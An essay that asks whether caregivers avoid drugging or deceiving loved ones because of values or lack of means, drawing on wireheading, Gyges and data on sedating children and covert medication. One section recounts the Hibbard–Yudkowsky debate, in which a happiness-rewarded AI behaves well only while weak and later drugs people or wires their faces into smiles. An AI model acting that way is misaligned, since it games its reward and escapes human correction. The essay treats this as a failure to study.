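# Why People Rarely Drug or Manipulate Those They Love: Values or Lack of Means

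## What does it mean to wirehead another person?

Wireheading another person means making them feel or seem happy through drugs, brain intervention or deception, without improving their life as they would judge it. A caregiver here is anyone who looks after or loves the person, whether a parent, partner, adult child, friend or paid carer. Nearly every caregiver has occasions to wirehead someone, but most don't seem to do it. They may care about more than whether the person seems happy, or they may have no good way to make the person seem happy.

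Suppose a woman's father has been low since his wife died. He eats little, has stopped seeing his friends, and tells her when she rings that the days are long. Somebody offers her a tasteless pill that would make him content for as long as she kept putting it in his coffee. He would still be widowed and without visitors, but he would no longer mind, and he wouldn't know why. No such pill exists, so nobody has observed whether a daughter would use it, which is a large part of what makes the question hard.

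### The rat and the lever

The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments with electrodes in rats' brains. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999) describes how Olds, working with Peter Milner at McGill University, put a rat with an electrode in its brain in an open enclosure and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. He noticed that the rat kept going back to where it had received the last burst. Olds and Milner then tested rats in a box with a lever and published the result in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions of rat brain* (1954). NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that the rats would keep pressing the lever for just a brief pulse to the septal area. Some pressed it for 24 hours without rest, at up to 5,000 presses an hour, according to a textbook caption, Macmillan's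 *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, which cites a 1956 article by Olds.

A reward signal in an animal's brain normally goes with something the animal needs, such as food when it is hungry. The current supplied the signal and left out the food. That is wireheading in the general sense: producing the feeling or signal of reward directly, without the good that it normally indicates. (Strictly, the lever-pressing shows only that the pulse made the rat repeat what it had just done. That the rat enjoyed it is a further inference, which is a reason to have "signal" in the definition as well as "feeling".)

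### From one head to two

The rat pressed its own lever, whereas the daughter would be acting on her father. She could tamper with either of two signs and make it unreliable. The first is his contentment, which normally indicates that something in his life is going tolerably well. The second is his cheerful voice on the phone, which normally indicates to her that he is content.

A drug or an electrode would change his feelings directly, while deception would change them through his beliefs. She might write him affectionate letters in the name of a brother who hasn't spoken to him for twenty years. His pleasure would be real and would come about in the ordinary way, by reading good news, but the news would be false because the brother is still estranged. Or she could make him look happier without making him feel better, by staging a cheerful photograph for the relatives or giving him just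 enough sedative that he stops crying at the table.

Some of these routes are much easier to take than others. Anyone can tell a lie, but dependable contentment drugs are not on the market. An explanation of people's restraint that works for drugs may therefore fail for lies.

### What falls outside

If the father hears from a doctor what an antidepressant does and decides to take it, nobody has wireheaded him, even if it is the same drug his daughter might have dropped in his coffee. He judged that it would help, and he can stop when he likes.

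Paternalism is interfering with someone's choices for their own benefit and without their consent. A daughter who pours her father's whisky down the sink in front of him is being paternalistic. But he can see what she did, shout at her, and buy another bottle, and she is worried about his liver rather than trying to produce a mood. The pill in the coffee is also paternalistic if she gives it for his sake, so paternalism and wireheading overlap. Covert medication, which means giving someone medicine without their knowledge, also partly overlaps with wireheading. A carer who crushes heart tablets into the jam of a man with dementia is hiding something from him, but she is trying to treat his heart, not change his mood.

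Drugging someone for one's own gain is also different from wireheading them. A son who sedates his father to get him to sign over the house doesn't care whether his father is happy. Such cases are evidence of how easy it is to drug a relative and get away with it, but poor evidence of what people do to someone whose happiness they want. Motives can also be mixed, so no definition will classify every case neatly. A daughter worn out by two years of her father's grief may want him to be content partly so that she can stop listening to it.

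The phrase "as they would judge it" also needs clarifying. A strong enough pill would make the father say his life was going well, so asking him after he had taken it would not be a reliable test. The judge has to be the father as he was before the first dose, with full knowledge of what is in the coffee, who put it there, and what has and hasn't changed in his life. If he would welcome the pill, it doesn't count as wireheading him, though giving it to him secretly may still wrong him.

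### Nozick's machine

Some people would gladly accept the pill, because people disagree about real good, meaning how well a person's life goes as distinct from how happy they feel or look. Hedonists about well-being hold that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. If they are right, and the pill has no painful after-effects, giving it to someone benefits them.

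The best-known objection to hedonism is the experience machine, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* in 1974 and revised in 1989. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes the later version. The machine gives users any experiences they might desire, such as writing a great poem or loving someone and being loved in return, but none of it is real. Users plug in for life and forget having done so, so knowing where their pleasure comes from can't spoil it. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs to stay outside to help others. If only how a life feels matters, people should accept. Most people surveyed decline, and many philosophers have concluded that contact with reality is itself good for a person. *The Experience Machine* notes that this is at best an inference to the best explanation,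 and that critics have proposed other explanations, including that people simply don't believe the machine would work as described.

Nozick asks what we would choose for our own lives, whereas the daughter is choosing for her father. She might turn down the machine for herself and still find his misery very hard to watch. Knowing which theory of well-being is correct wouldn't tell us what she will do either, since she could act as though hedonism were false even if it were true. If she keeps the pill out of his coffee because of her values, the explanation lies in the values she actually holds, whether or not they are correct.

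### Hibbard and Yudkowsky

The puzzle about human restraint came out of an argument about machines. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought it hopeless to constrain a very intelligent machine by laws, because laws are ambiguous and the machine would look for loopholes. *Super-intelligent machines* (Hibbard, 2001) proposed giving it an emotion instead. Engineers would first train a simple system to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then use that system as the source of reward for a more capable machine, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machine had just done. The machine would also learn to predict future happiness and take its predictions as rewards. Hibbard's model was a mother's love for her children. He warned against reducing this to a single number such as average happiness, because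 that might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people.

Two years later, in a thread on the SL4 mailing list titled *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) turned the idea into a draft regulation requiring any learning machine above a certain speed to have human happiness as its only initial reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), replied that a drug he called "euphoride" would satisfy the rule, and so would quintillions of microscopic mannequins. He added that the machine would appear to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people, or calculated that it would lose the fight.

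Hibbard (2003) replied the next day that Yudkowsky had described a reflex, not an intelligence. He argued that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world and uses it to predict the long-term effects of its actions. In his account, a baby at first loves its mother for touch, warmth and milk, and as its mind grows, those simple values become attached to a rich picture of who she is. Hibbard used himself as an example. The sound of happiness in his wife's voice rewards him, yet he never considers "giving her drugs or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording."

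It's a good observation, but it supports less than Hibbard needed. He says he can't speak for others and, more importantly, he had no euphoride. Any drug he could have bought would probably have made his wife sound wrong before long, and a tape recording can't hold a conversation. Yudkowsky's remark that the machine behaves well while it is weak applies equally to a husband.

The two men resumed the argument in June 2006, after Yudkowsky had circulated a draft chapter asking whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in a thread headed *Two draft papers*, objected that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and wouldn't mistake a smiley for one. By then he had also replaced the hard-wired recogniser with one that kept learning from human agreement. Yudkowsky (2006) replied in the same thread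 that the machine could fail without making that mistake. Its trainers would have no chance to correct it for counting molecular smileys as smiles until it was able to make them, and by then correction would come too late. A few days later he clarified that any competent system can tell a smiley from a smile, but whether it classes both as "good" depends on how it generalises from its training examples, and greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that it will generalise as its makers hoped.

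*Magical Categories*, a later essay by Yudkowsky, supposes that Hibbard did manage to convey exactly which human expressions count as smiles. The machine would seem to work as long as it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Later it would wire their faces into a permanent smile. Unlike the molecular smileys, which come from a mistaken concept of happiness, the wired faces come from a correct concept of a smile and a horrible way of obtaining it. A daughter with the pill is closer to this second case, because she knows perfectly well what a happy father looks like.

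### Two explanations

Humans are an awkward case for this argument. They seem to be motivated partly by the kind of reward Hibbard wanted to build, since the happiness of someone they love is pleasant to them. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's social drives, argues in *Social drives 1* that sympathy even gives people some motive to slip antidepressants into unhappy people's drinks. If a creature rewarded by smiles takes the easiest way to get them, we would expect people to secretly drug those they love much more often than they do.

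According to the capability explanation, people refrain because the means are unreliable or have serious drawbacks, or because misuse is likely to be detected and punished. Antidepressants take weeks and don't help everyone; sedatives would make the daughter's father drowsy and might make him fall. His doctor or neighbours could notice, and if he found out, she might lose him altogether. The police might also get involved. On this view she is like Yudkowsky's young machine, which behaves well only because it has no better option. A reader commenting on *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* applies similar reasoning to the wish for other people's approval: we can't edit our own minds, and other people are hard to fool, so faking success usually isn't worth it. Wanting approval isn't the same as wanting someone to be happy, but in both cases people may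 act honestly only because cheating is difficult.

The values explanation is that people refrain because they care about the other's real good or are unwilling to override the other's will. If that is right, they would not give someone they love the pill even if it were free, perfect and undetectable. A person can have either motive without the other. A daughter might be convinced that the pill would do her father good but not give it to him because he has told her he doesn't want anything like it. Another might have no qualms about overriding her father's will but see no point in making him content when she wants him to have his friends back.

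Both explanations can be true, of different people or even of the same person. A daughter may be too fond of her father to drug him and also afraid of being caught, and either motive alone would explain her good behaviour today.

An early dispute over the values explanation was about whether sympathy is enough to produce the values that keep people from wireheading others. Robin Lee Powell, another member of the SL4 list, told Hibbard in June 2006 that his machine would find the human pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that nobody would recognise people in that state as satisfied with their lives. He said Powell plainly wouldn't do it to anyone, and asked why a machine that understood people equally well would. Powell answered that he cared about what people say they want, while the machine would care only about what makes them happy. Hibbard (2006) replied that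 the machine would take into account what people say, since that is part of how they express their emotions, and that the most moral parts of himself and others seemed to him to come from concern for other people's happiness. Hibbard thus thought that wanting the father to be happy, with a good enough understanding of him, leads to respect for his wishes. Powell thought this respect had to be there separately, and that no amount of patching would produce it from a reward for happiness.

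## How could we tell values from lack of means?

Hibbard and Powell disagreed about what goes on inside people who refrain, but both could observe only that people do refrain. Suppose the widower with the coffee has two daughters, Ruth and Clare, who both ring him every evening and have never drugged him. Ruth would do it tomorrow if she could buy an effective, untraceable pill, but Clare still wouldn't. As long as nobody sells such a pill, their brother could watch them for thirty years without learning which of them would use it.

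We would expect restraint in ordinary life under either explanation, and an observation favours one over the other only if it is more likely under that explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of caregivers would refrain if values held them back, and 97% would if they only lacked the means. Seeing one more caregiver refrain would then multiply the odds in favour of values by only 99/97, or about 1.02. If caregivers had a perfect pill within easy reach, the figures might be 90% and 10%, and seeing one leave it unused would multiply those odds by nine.

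### A formula for one decision

A simple formula helps to find the situations in which the two explanations come apart. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. A caregiver acts when

*q*(*aH* − *bD*) > *r* + *c* + *pS*

On the left, *H* is the gain in apparent happiness and *D* is the harm to the person's real good. The caregiver gives these the weights *a* and *b*, and *q* is the chance that the method works. On the right, *r* is her reluctance to override the other person's will, *c* is the money and trouble the method takes, *p* is the chance of detection, and *S* is the penalty, which includes anything the police might do and her father never speaking to her again.

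The general idea comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources elsewhere, given the chance of conviction and the punishment. Becker argued that some people become criminals because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, not because their basic motivation does. This is the capability explanation applied to crime in general. But Becker also allowed for a person's "willingness to commit an illegal act", which the formula here splits into *b* and *r*.

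Let *H* = 10, *a* = 1 and *S* = 10, and suppose neither sister is reluctant to override her father's will (*r* = 0). Ruth gives harm a weight of 1 and Clare a weight of 3. The poor tool works 30% of the time, costs 2 and has a 50% chance of detection. The easy tool works 95% of the time, costs 0.1 and has a 1% chance of detection.

| Who, and with what | *q*(*aH* − *bD*) | *r* + *c* + *pS* | Result |
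|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, poor tool, *D* = 4 | 1.8 | 7 | refrains |
| Ruth, easy tool, *D* = 4 | 5.7 | 0.2 | acts |
| Clare, poor tool, *D* = 4 | −0.6 | 7 | refrains |
| Clare, easy tool, *D* = 4 | −1.9 | 0.2 | refrains |
| Clare, easy tool, *D* = 1 | 6.65 | 0.2 | acts |

With the poor tool, both sisters refrain, but so would someone who didn't care at all about the father's real good (3 against 7). The sisters differ when the tool is easy. Clare thinks the pill would do more harm than good, so she considers a more reliable version worse.

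The number of things that improve at once also matters. If Ruth's drug becomes reliable but stays expensive and easy to detect, she still refrains (5.7 against 7). She also refrains if it becomes hard to detect but still seldom works (1.8 against 2.1), or if the only change is a lower price. Any two of these improvements together would lead her to use it. These results depend on the numbers chosen, but they show how an experiment that changes only one thing could find restraint in someone whose reasons are entirely practical.

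### A nearly harmless pill

In the last row of the table, suppose a chemist removes most of the pill's bad effects, so that *D* falls from 4 to 1. Clare cares about harm as much as before, but she now puts the pill in the coffee. She would hold back only if *r* were above 6.45.

"Values" therefore covers both concern about harm and refusal to override the other person's will. If the tool is harmless, only the refusal is still a reason not to use it. While the pill was harmful, nobody could have told whether Clare's *r* was 0 or 8.

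Some people would deny that a secret contentment pill could ever be nearly harmless. They might think a widower who no longer minds his wife's death has lost something important, however well he sleeps. For them, consent offers another way to separate the two motives. Suppose the father learns all about the pill and asks for it. Giving it to him would no longer override his will, so *r* drops to zero, while any harm to his real good remains. A daughter who had objected only to going behind his back would now fetch it for him, but a daughter who thinks he needs to grieve might still refuse. (This would no longer be wireheading, but her answer would still reveal her motive.)

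The formula probably treats refusal too much like something a large enough benefit can outweigh. If the father were so miserable that the pill would add 20 to his apparent happiness instead of 10, Clare's reluctance would have to exceed 15.95 to stop her. Somebody who would never drug a parent, however miserable the parent was, is better described as following a rule against it than as having a large *r*. The formula also leaves out the harm done by a drug that fails to cheer him up. For example, a sedative can make him fall without making him happier.

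### The ring of Gyges

The original form of this test appears in Plato's *The Republic*, written more than two thousand years ago. Glaucon tells Socrates about Gyges, a shepherd in the service of the king of Lydia. An earthquake opens the ground where his flock is grazing, and inside Gyges finds a corpse wearing a gold ring. He takes the ring and discovers that turning it on his finger makes him invisible. He gets himself sent to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom.

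Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man. He predicts that both would steal, kill and sleep with whomever they liked, which would prove that people are just only "of necessity". He has no evidence for this and is arguing on behalf of people who believe it. But the method is sound, because it removes the fear of punishment without changing the person's values.

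He also saw that rewards for good behaviour can hide a person's motive. If people honour the just man, nobody can tell whether he loves justice or the honours, so Glaucon insists that the just man must have a reputation for injustice. To test Clare properly, we would have to make sure that nobody ever praised her for being good to her father. Glaucon adds that people would privately think a man who never misused the ring was an idiot, but would praise him in front of one another because they fear suffering injustice themselves. If he is right, what people say about drugging relatives is weak evidence of what they would do.

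The ring brings *p* down to zero, but it doesn't make a bad drug work. Even if Ruth were invisible, she would still refrain with the poor tool, by 1.8 to 2. Cicero, who retold the story in his treatise on duties, had a better example. He imagined a man who could get his name into rich men's wills by snapping his fingers, with no chance that anyone would suspect. That method always works and takes no effort. Cicero thought a good man wouldn't use it, but Marcus Crassus would dance in the forum if someone offered it to him. He expected few people to refrain from wrongdoing if they were sure of secrecy and impunity. That is more plausible than Glaucon's claim that no man would refrain, and it allows values to explain some people's restraint and lack of means to explain other people's.

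Gyges and Crassus, however, want something for themselves, whereas Ruth wants her father to stop crying. A person who would never steal, even while invisible, might secretly give Ruth's father the pill and feel no guilt. We therefore can't treat the rate of theft among people who think nobody is watching as the rate at which people would secretly drug those they love.

Some philosophers of Cicero's time dismissed the story because no such ring could exist. Cicero agreed that it couldn't, but said they had missed the point, which was to ask what they would do if it did. If they said they would do whatever served their interests, they admitted to having a criminal mind. If they said they would still behave well, they conceded that people should avoid wrongdoing for its own sake. Cicero's question works well for winning an argument but less well for finding out what people would do, because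 people can lie and may not know the answer.

In a modern version, described in tutor2u's *Aggression*, a set of study notes, Dodd (1985) asked 229 psychology undergraduates what they would do if they could do anything humanly possible without being detected or held responsible. Raters classed 36% of the answers as antisocial and 26% as criminal. But the question was open-ended, so a student who gave a harmless answer hadn't had to reject a harmful option.

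Woolf (2013), in *Cicero and Gyges*, asks whether such a far-fetched story can tell us about human beings. He discusses the classicist T. H. Irwin's reply that we all sometimes have the chance to do wrong with impunity. Woolf objects that we are never certain of impunity, and that certainty would remove a whole kind of constraint. How much this matters depends on the penalty. In the table, a 1% chance of detection adds only 0.1 to the right-hand side. If Ruth is terrified of losing her father for good and sets the penalty at 1,000, the same 1% adds 10, and she doesn't use even the easy tool (5.7 against 10.1). Someone may therefore refrain out of fear even when she is very unlikely to be caught.

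Secrecy also can't stop Ruth from imagining her father's face if he knew. Whether this imagined shame counts as a value is a further question, and it involves what *Social drives 1* calls Approval Reward, the reward a person gets from believing that someone they like thinks well of them.

### Seeing who responds

Researchers can't give people the power to act without consequences, so they change the incentives, or compare people who face different ones, and see whether behaviour differs. In *Effects of Deindividuation Variables on Stealing Among Halloween Trick-or-Treaters*, Diener, Fraser and colleagues gave about 1,300 children a chance to steal sweets and money while hidden observers watched. The children stole significantly more when they were anonymous, and also when they were in a group. Comparing anonymous children with identifiable ones shows that being identifiable restrains some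 of them, but not which ones, because a child who took nothing while identifiable might have been honest or merely careful.

Asking people about their morals as well as their incentives gets closer to an answer. Kroneberg, Heintze and Mehlkop (2010), in *The interplay of moral norms and instrumental incentives in crime causation*, surveyed 2,130 adults in Dresden about their willingness to shoplift and to commit tax fraud. Only those who did not feel bound by moral norms weighed costs and benefits as economists assume. Incentives made no difference among people who had strongly internalised norms and no ready excuse for breaking them. Ruth and Clare differ in roughly this way when the pill is harmful. But the survey measured only what people said they were willing to do, and neither offence involves a loved one.

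Clare may never do the calculation that the formula describes. Max Planck Institute's *Morals Influence Whether Police Encounters Deter Young Offenders* reports that young people with weak morals thought detection considerably more likely after the police had caught them, while those with stronger morals hardly changed their view. The researchers suggest that people with strong morals rarely or never consider committing crimes, so the risk of being caught is irrelevant to them. *Deterrence perceptions, self-control ability and the moral filter* describes a "moral filter" that determines whether a person considers an offence at all, and a survey of adolescent shoplifting gave the idea some support.

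This makes everyday restraint even harder to interpret. Most people have probably never considered secretly drugging a parent into contentment. Perhaps their morals keep the thought from arising, or perhaps it doesn't arise because no chemist sells such a drug. In the second case, seeing one advertised might be enough to make them consider it.

### A husband who can still drive

If a husband drives the children to school, does half the cooking and earns half the money, his wife has a reason to keep him alert even if she doesn't care how his life goes. She would have the same reason if she could drug him without ever being caught. Anyone who watched her turn down a perfect sedative might mistake her self-interest for concern about his real good.

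*Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (Barclay, 2025) models this kind of self-interest mathematically. In the model, you benefit from keeping a cooperative partner available, so helping them secretly can be worth the effort, but the benefit is smaller if you could easily replace them. Suppose each round of cooperation brings the wife a net gain of 2, and her husband has a 30% chance of remaining available after the current round. She can secretly help him, which takes effort equivalent to 1 and raises that chance to 80%. If he remains available, the partnership has a 30% chance of continuing after each later round. If she couldn't replace him, helping would be worth about 1.43 to her, so she should do it. If she had a 50% chance of finding an equally good partner, helping would be worth only about 0.71, so she shouldn't.

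Experiments that Barclay describes found a similar pattern. People played a cooperation game and could then help their partner anonymously. They were more willing to help a cooperative partner when this kept the partner in the game than when it only increased the partner's earnings, and less willing to keep the partner in the game if a good replacement was available. These results show that anonymous kindness needn't come from caring how well the other person does, although the players weren't married to each other and some may have grown fond of a cooperative partner.

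We can reduce this confound by looking at people who can do nothing for their caregivers, such as a man with advanced dementia. If his daughter still won't sedate him just to make him look content, her need for his help is a poor explanation. Self-interest may even give her a reason to sedate him, because a drowsy father is less work.

Barclay's model explains why protecting a partner can benefit the protector, but it doesn't explain what the wife has in mind. Barclay suggests that the same principle may explain how friends who begin by exchanging favours can come to care so deeply about each other that they stop keeping count of the favours. A wife whose concern began that way may now care about her husband for his own sake.

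### What the caregiver believes

Every quantity in the formula is the caregiver's own estimate. Suppose the chemist has made the pill nearly harmless but Clare hasn't heard. She still thinks *D* is 4, so she doesn't use the pill. Her brother, who has read the leaflet, concludes that she refuses on principle, when in fact she is wrong about the pill. Critics of the experience machine raise a similar doubt about the people who turn it down.

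Underestimating harm makes caring people look callous. A son who wrongly thinks that sleeping tablets are harmless would give them to his mother if he had an easy way to do it, however much he cared about avoiding harm, because he would expect none. So if someone has secretly drugged a relative, we can't conclude that he didn't care about her real good.

The remedy is to find out what caregivers believe and, where possible, correct their mistakes. If Clare accepts that the pill is nearly harmless and still doesn't use it, fear of harm can't be her reason. But she might say she accepts this while still doubting it, which is a problem for any study that describes an imaginary drug and asks people whether they would use it.

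### Cases that nobody discovers

Most of what the public knows about people who drug their relatives comes from cases that someone noticed. If 1,000 caregivers used the easy tool and 100 used the poor one, with detection rates of 1% and 50%, the police would hear of 10 people who used the easy tool and 50 who used the poor one. The poor tool would appear five times as common in police files, even though ten times as many caregivers used the easy one. The files would probably also overrepresent dangerous drugs, because a father is more likely to get a blood test if he collapses than if he cheers up.

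Glaucon makes this point when he says that the perfectly unjust man has to keep his reputation for justice, because "he who is found out is nobody." An absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that caregivers refrain, since we would see nearly the same thing if a few hundred people used the easy tool as if nobody did.

To measure restraint, a study has to count cases whether or not anyone is caught, as Diener and colleagues did by hiding their observers. Researchers can't easily observe families secretly at home, but they can ask carers in confidence what they put in the food.

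## What do families and carers do when the means are already cheap?

Many carers admit to hiding medicine in food when researchers ask them. In 2000 Treloar and colleagues published a survey of 34 hospital and residential settings for people with dementia in England. Carers hid medicine in food in 71% of them, according to *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry*.

Nobody can buy the pill that Ruth wants, but families have had cruder methods for centuries. Parents have quietened children with opium, antihistamines and, more recently, phones, and most lie to their children at least occasionally. Carers tell people with dementia that a dead husband is out on an errand. In the mid-twentieth century, thousands of families agreed to brain surgery for a relative. So it isn't true in general that people rarely drug or deceive those they love. It may still be true for a healthy adult like the widower,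 but none of the surveys below covers his situation.

Some of this isn't wireheading, since some hidden pills treat an illness and some lies are meant to make a child obedient rather than happy. In many cases, people still disagree about whether the person's life got better.

### Opium for crying babies

Godfrey's Cordial, a mixture of opium, treacle, water and spices, was sold in England from the eighteenth century. Hudson's *The poor child's nurse* quotes the apothecary John Quincy, who complained even then that nurses gave children medicine to make them sleep "more for their own Ease than anything else."

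By the middle of the nineteenth century there were at least ten brands of opium mixture. The Victorian Web cites one account in which five out of six working-class families in Manchester used opium habitually. A druggist in the city admitted selling five or six gallons a week of an unbranded mixture known as "quietness". Neither figure shows how many babies were given opium, because adults also took it for coughs, aches and pains.

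The main users were mothers who worked in the fields or in industry, many of whom had to go back to work soon after giving birth. Hudson retells the story of Mary Cotton, a twenty-year-old lace worker who tried many times to stop giving her baby Godfrey's. She found she could keep her badly paid job, and so feed the family, only if she drugged the child. It's hard to say whether she did it for the baby or for herself, since they both lived on her wages.

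The Science Museum explains that people called opium the "Poor Child's Nurse" because it stopped hungry babies from crying. Crying normally signals that a baby needs something. Opium removed that true signal and left the baby hungry, unlike Olds's current, which gave rats a false signal of reward.

Many parents didn't know what they were giving. Mrs Winslow's Soothing Syrup contained morphine and alcohol, but its makers advertised it as "perfectly harmless and very pleasant to taste". Buyers had no way of knowing the contents, according to the DEA Museum's *Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup*. Some mothers probably used it in good faith, but ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Newspapers were raising concerns about laudanum, an opium tincture, in the 1840s. From the 1860s several Californian children died or fell into comas after overdoses of the syrup, apparently without much effect on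 its popularity. Mary Cotton also knew enough to want to stop. By about 1900, though, makers of gripe cordial were printing "without laudanum" on their labels, presumably because parents preferred it.

North Marston History's *The Fatal Effect of Godfrey's Cordial* (2021) reprints a report of the inquest on Thomas Walker, who was eleven weeks old. His mother had given him Godfrey's and another opiate to stop him crying, and he grew emaciated and died at her side. The inquest heard that his parents had otherwise treated him very kindly, and returned a verdict of natural death. A single inquest can't show how often kind parents drugged their babies, but clearly some did. The verdict also suggests that they had little to fear from the law, even if the baby died.

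### Medicines for a quiet journey

Parents can buy sedating antihistamines over the counter as allergy remedies. Shan Yin, a paediatrician in Denver, searched American poison-centre records for exposures classed as "malicious". Time reported that he found 1,634 such exposures to drugs or alcohol among children under seven between 2000 and 2008. *Drugging kids for parents' relief is abuse* (2010) gives 1,439, which fits better with the average of about 160 a year that both reports quote. More than half of the cases involved at least one sedating drug, as did 17 of the 18 deaths.

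The count of 160 cases a year in the United States doesn't show that parents rarely sedate their children, because it covers only "malicious" cases, in which somebody intended to harm the child. It leaves out most of the people who matter here, such as a father who drugs his son so that they can both get some sleep. It also includes only reported cases, and Yin thought the true number was much higher. He suggested that some carers wanted to punish the child, while others wanted a rest from childcare. He considered the second group to be maltreating the child too, whatever they intended.

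When a child dies, an expert panel can examine the carer's intent more closely. *Pediatric Fatalities Associated With Over-the-Counter Cough and Cold Medications* (2021) covers children under twelve who died between 2008 and 2016. The panel judged that the medicine had caused or might have caused 40 of 180 deaths, and that in 22 of those 40 the carer had not been trying to treat an illness. Six children were murdered, and seven died after a carer used the medicine to sedate them. An earlier review, *Pediatric fatalities associated with over the counter (nonprescription) cough and cold medications*, also found that some carers had been treating symptoms while others had wanted to sedate or mistreat the child. All the children who died in daycare settings were under two.

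The number of deaths is a poor guide to how many parents sedate a child who then wakes up safely. Even the true incidence of child homicide by poison is uncertain, according to *Paediatric poisoning fatalities* (Dervišević, Ajanović and colleagues, 2026).

Surveys about travel cover more ordinary behaviour. The Armidale Express reported on an Australian survey, commissioned by the insurer GIO, of 3,700 parents who took long road trips. In New South Wales, where about 600 of them lived, 18% of drivers admitted to sedating their children for the journey. About four in five families gave their children hand-held computer games.

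Many more parents chose the games than the drug, as the last two figures show, although the aim was the same and neither was hard to get. A small child is also unlikely to know what an antihistamine is for, so difficulty of access and fear of detection probably don't explain the gap. Many parents must have thought that the drug was worse for the child, or that giving it was wrong. There is also a practical reason to avoid it, since a senior doctor at a Sydney children's hospital warned that it is unpredictable and can have the opposite effect and cause hallucinations. Some parents who had used it presumably didn't admit it.

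About 2,500 people answered an online poll on the parenting website BabyCenter about sedating children on flights, Andrews reported in FlightGlobal. A third said they would never consider it, and another 24% said they had never felt the need. Eighteen per cent were happy to do it, and about a fifth would consider it. Anyone who visited the site could answer, so the percentages may not represent parents in general. The poll is still useful because it separates parents who reject sedation from those who have never felt the need for it.

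In a survey that Fortune (2024) reported, 45% of parents who gave their child melatonin, a hormone taken as a sleep aid, said a doctor had recommended it, and 13% had given it at least 50 times. *Hypnotics use in children 0–18 months* reports that the sleep-inducing drug infants and toddlers in Norway most often receive is an antihistamine not approved for children under two, and that evidence on the effects and safety of such drugs in small children is lacking. Parents who use these drugs may not be choosing between the child's interests and their own, since an exhausted toddler may need sleep as badly as they do.

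The relief is more obviously the parents' own when they use over-the-counter medicines to control a child's behaviour. *"Social Medication" and the Control of Children* (Allotey, Reidpath and Elisha, 2004) calls this "social medication" and reports it as one of three striking themes in interviews with 40 Australian parents of children under five. Interviews with 40 people can't show how common the practice is, and its frequency may vary between countries and drugs. In a Pakistani survey of 418 parents, *Parental awareness and practices regarding paracetamol use in children*, nearly all used paracetamol for fever and only a small proportion for sedation.

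### Screens and false threats

Parents seem to have fewer doubts about screens. In *Exploring the Beliefs of Latine Mothers and Fathers from Diverse Backgrounds*, 90% of the parents interviewed said phones and tablets helped them manage their young children's behaviour. They used the devices to soothe a fussy child, get chores done or have a break. One mother, Lorena, said she gave her child her phone when they were out but not at home, because outside "he screams or people look at you". The formula in the previous section counted other people's disapproval as a reason not to act, but it was one of Lorena's reasons for handing over the phone.

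A parent who stops a tantrum by handing over a device might be making later ones more likely. Konok, Binet and colleagues (2024), in *Cure for tantrums?*, warn that relying on devices could make it harder for children to learn to manage their own anger and frustration. The influence could also run the other way, since a child with a bad temper gives a parent more reasons to use a device, so they surveyed 265 parents twice, beginning in 2020.

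Lying takes even less effort. *Parenting by Lying* (Setoh, Low and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on parents who lie to influence their children. Some lies are meant to make the child obey, as when a parent threatens to call the police or promises a trip to Disneyland that will never happen. Others are meant to change how the child feels, as when a parent says that a dead cat has gone to live on a farm or that terrible piano playing was beautiful.

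In one study, about 78% of American parents and 98% of Chinese parents admitted to lying of this sort. *Exposure to Parenting by Lying in Childhood* gives 84% for the United States. Parents who felt strongly about teaching their children not to lie were just as likely to admit it as other parents, so believing in honesty doesn't seem to stop people from lying to their own child. Among young American adults surveyed, 90% said their parents had lied to them, but only 5% said it happened often.

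Many of these lies aren't meant to make the child happier. In the Australian driving survey, 64% of parents had threatened to stop the car and leave their children behind. Presumably few of them meant it, and a child who believed it wouldn't have felt better. Lies about a pet or a piano piece are closer to wireheading. We don't know how many parents tell these comforting lies, because Setoh and colleagues say researchers still need better measures to separate lies that protect a child's feelings from lies that frighten children or make them obey.

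We also don't know whether the lies do harm. Children who hear more of them tend to lie more to their parents, to be less attached to them, and to have more emotional and behavioural problems. But difficult children might provoke more lies, and parents with little self-control might lie more and also be worse parents in other ways. Setoh and colleagues think that some kindly meant lies could be good for children, but researchers have yet to test this.

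One mother in the research told her child that a shop had no sweets. She thought the lie would save money and have no bad effects. She was weighing pros and cons much as the formula describes, and she expected *D* to be zero.

### Pills in the yogurt

Treloar's figure of 71% is a share of institutions, so a ward that hid one tablet for one patient counts the same as a home that hid tablets at every meal. *Adult Patients with Difficulty Swallowing Oral Dosage Forms* includes a study that counted people instead, in which 23.3% of 1,943 care residents received at least one drug mixed into food or drink. But this figure includes people who knew about the drug and took it in food because they couldn't swallow a tablet, so the share given drugs without their knowledge must be lower, perhaps much lower.

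Carers don't usually regard covert medication as shameful. *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry* cites studies in which about 70% of staff working with vulnerable patients had faced the dilemma of whether to medicate someone covertly, and almost all of them thought it was sometimes justified. It also cites a report from a clinic in India, where covert medication of people with schizophrenia was common.

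Staff hide medicine partly for the patient's sake and partly for their own. According to *Medication administration in aged care facilities*, a review of research on care homes, they do so when residents refuse medicine or behave in ways that staff find challenging. Staff consider this quicker and less invasive than physical or verbal pressure. *Medication refusal in residential aged care homes* also says that it takes less time than, for instance, asking a resident three times. In the nursing home described in *Care That Matters*, a resident asked for a sandwich, but staff gave the resident yogurt to make sure the medicine was swallowed.

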